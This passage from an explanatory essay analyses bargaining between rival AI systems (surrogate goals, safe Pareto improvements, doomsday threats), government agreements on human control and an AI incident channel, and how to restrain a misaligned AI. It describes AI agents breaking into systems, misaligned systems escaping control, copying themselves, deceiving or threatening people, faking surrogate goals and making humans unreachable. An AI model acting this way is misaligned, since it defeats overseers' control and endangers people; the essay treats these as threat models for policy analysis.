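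This would remove the real clash, but the outsider must have no influence over how A and B play. A third system like C would be a bad buyer because it could buy the right cheaply, forge evidence that made A and B distrust each other, and collect 24 when both chose "dare". A and B would also need enough wealth to make the payment, and something to stop them from refusing to pay. Such a contract would be hard to enforce when the alternative to paying is a war that one side expects to win.

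DiGiovanni describes a more direct version, in which the sides simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting. They would have to agree on an accurate simulation, and A might have to reveal the cyberweapons that secrecy protects.

### Why a rival might refuse

A scheme that would make everyone better off can still fail if the parties change their demands because it exists. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI system insists on a half share in a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under the safer arrangement, both systems keep their demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device. This is still a catastrophe for anyone caught in the struggle, though a smaller one.

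The second system might reject the arrangement because it fears that the first will resist more firmly once the device is ruled out. The first worries that the second will demand more now that disagreement does less harm. Each side could promise to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. But a system could keep this promise after raising its demand in advance. It might ask for 60 per cent because it expects a safety scheme, when it would have asked for only half if it had known the other side would refuse one. Rivals may want proof that nobody has done this, and DiGiovanni considers it an open question what proof they would need.

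A system that refuses the scheme might also bargain harder against those that use it, if it takes their participation as a sign of weakness. Two willing systems may also prefer different schemes, restarting the original dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a version of this problem when they tested their methods on randomly generated games. Payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

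DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already expects threats to be harmless may be less careful about what it demands than one with a real stake in the outcome. If A has already built an irrevocable device aimed at B's real data centres, nobody can redirect it to a substitute. Rushing to commit could therefore rule out the safest arrangements before anyone has considered them.

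DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably, but not almost certainly, use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by people. He worries, among other things, that developers might block them by accident. For example, a rule against changing its values without human approval could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal if no humans were left to ask. He suggests an exception for that situation and expects it to add little risk. This seems optimistic, because a misaligned system could describe almost any change to its values as a surrogate goal, and the exception might give it a reason to make people unreachable. Developers could avoid the problem by approving specific surrogate goals in advance.

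### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed on little that would limit automated retaliation beyond broad principles about human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia, which has the best-known automatic launch system, joined neither statement.

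These statements cover the most dangerous kind of retaliation, but not cyberattacks on data centres, which is what A threatens. They also don't specify how much human control is enough, so a crew with one minute to override a machine might satisfy the wording. They don't provide for inspections either, and no government would willingly open its nuclear command software to a rival. Their main use is probably political, because a leader who had publicly promised human control would find it awkward to announce a dead hand, which can't deter anyone unless it is announced.

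The newest agreement, announced after a summit in September 2026, provides for a regular dialogue on AI between the United States and China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Both include the channel, though the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

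The announcement left out most of the details that would make the channel useful. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no start date and did not say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Americans also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as proposed.

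Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what the planned channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

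That domestic step is essential, because a government can't warn its rival about an attack it doesn't know about. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the responsible side could not have used a channel between governments to send a warning for the first nine days. A also needs some reason to believe B, because B will be tempted to say that its agents escaped if it attacked deliberately. B could make an honest explanation more convincing by shutting the agents down, sharing their records and offering to pay for the damage.

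The channel is useful only if someone can act on what the caller says. A truthful call from B changes nothing if A's software retaliates within an hour and has no override, whereas a nine-day wait gives the two governments time to compare evidence. They could also agree on a minimum delay before any automatic retaliation, which would be more precise than a promise of human control.

### What rivals could verify, and what could bind a misaligned AI

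Agreements and designs differ in how much one side would have to reveal about its weapons to prove that it was complying.

| Measure | What a rival could check | Would it restrain a misaligned AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little without inspecting secret command systems | Only if the controls keep the system out |
| Incident channel | Whether the other side calls, and whether its account matches the evidence | No, but it could help governments respond together |
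| Minimum delay | A short program on a sealed device, but not whether a second device exists | Only if the system cannot alter or replace the device |
| Signalling rule | The rule, if published, and the visible actions | Only if someone else controls the signal |
| Surrogate goal | The agent's real goals, which nobody can yet verify | Possibly, if the system expects to gain from it |

A minimum delay is probably the most practical of these for two cooperating governments. Inspectors can understand a timer, and the owner need not reveal how its weapons work. A government that cheated by hiding a second device would risk an accident with it, and the device would deter no one until the government admitted it existed.

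Promises between governments don't bind an AI system that has escaped their control. Such a system might use a human-control rule to work out which people to deceive or threaten. Restraining it would take physical arrangements that don't depend on its cooperation, such as keeping it away from launch systems and putting the override on equipment it can't reach. The system might also copy itself and build weapons elsewhere, and a treaty on declared weapons would not cover those.

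Safe Pareto improvements are the exception because, as DiGiovanni points out, a misaligned system has no clear reason to sabotage a scheme that benefits every party, including itself. It might prefer a harmless substitute target or a symbolic contest to a war that could destroy it. But people would have to know what the system valued before relying on its word, and a system that planned to attack would have good reason to claim a surrogate goal it did not have.
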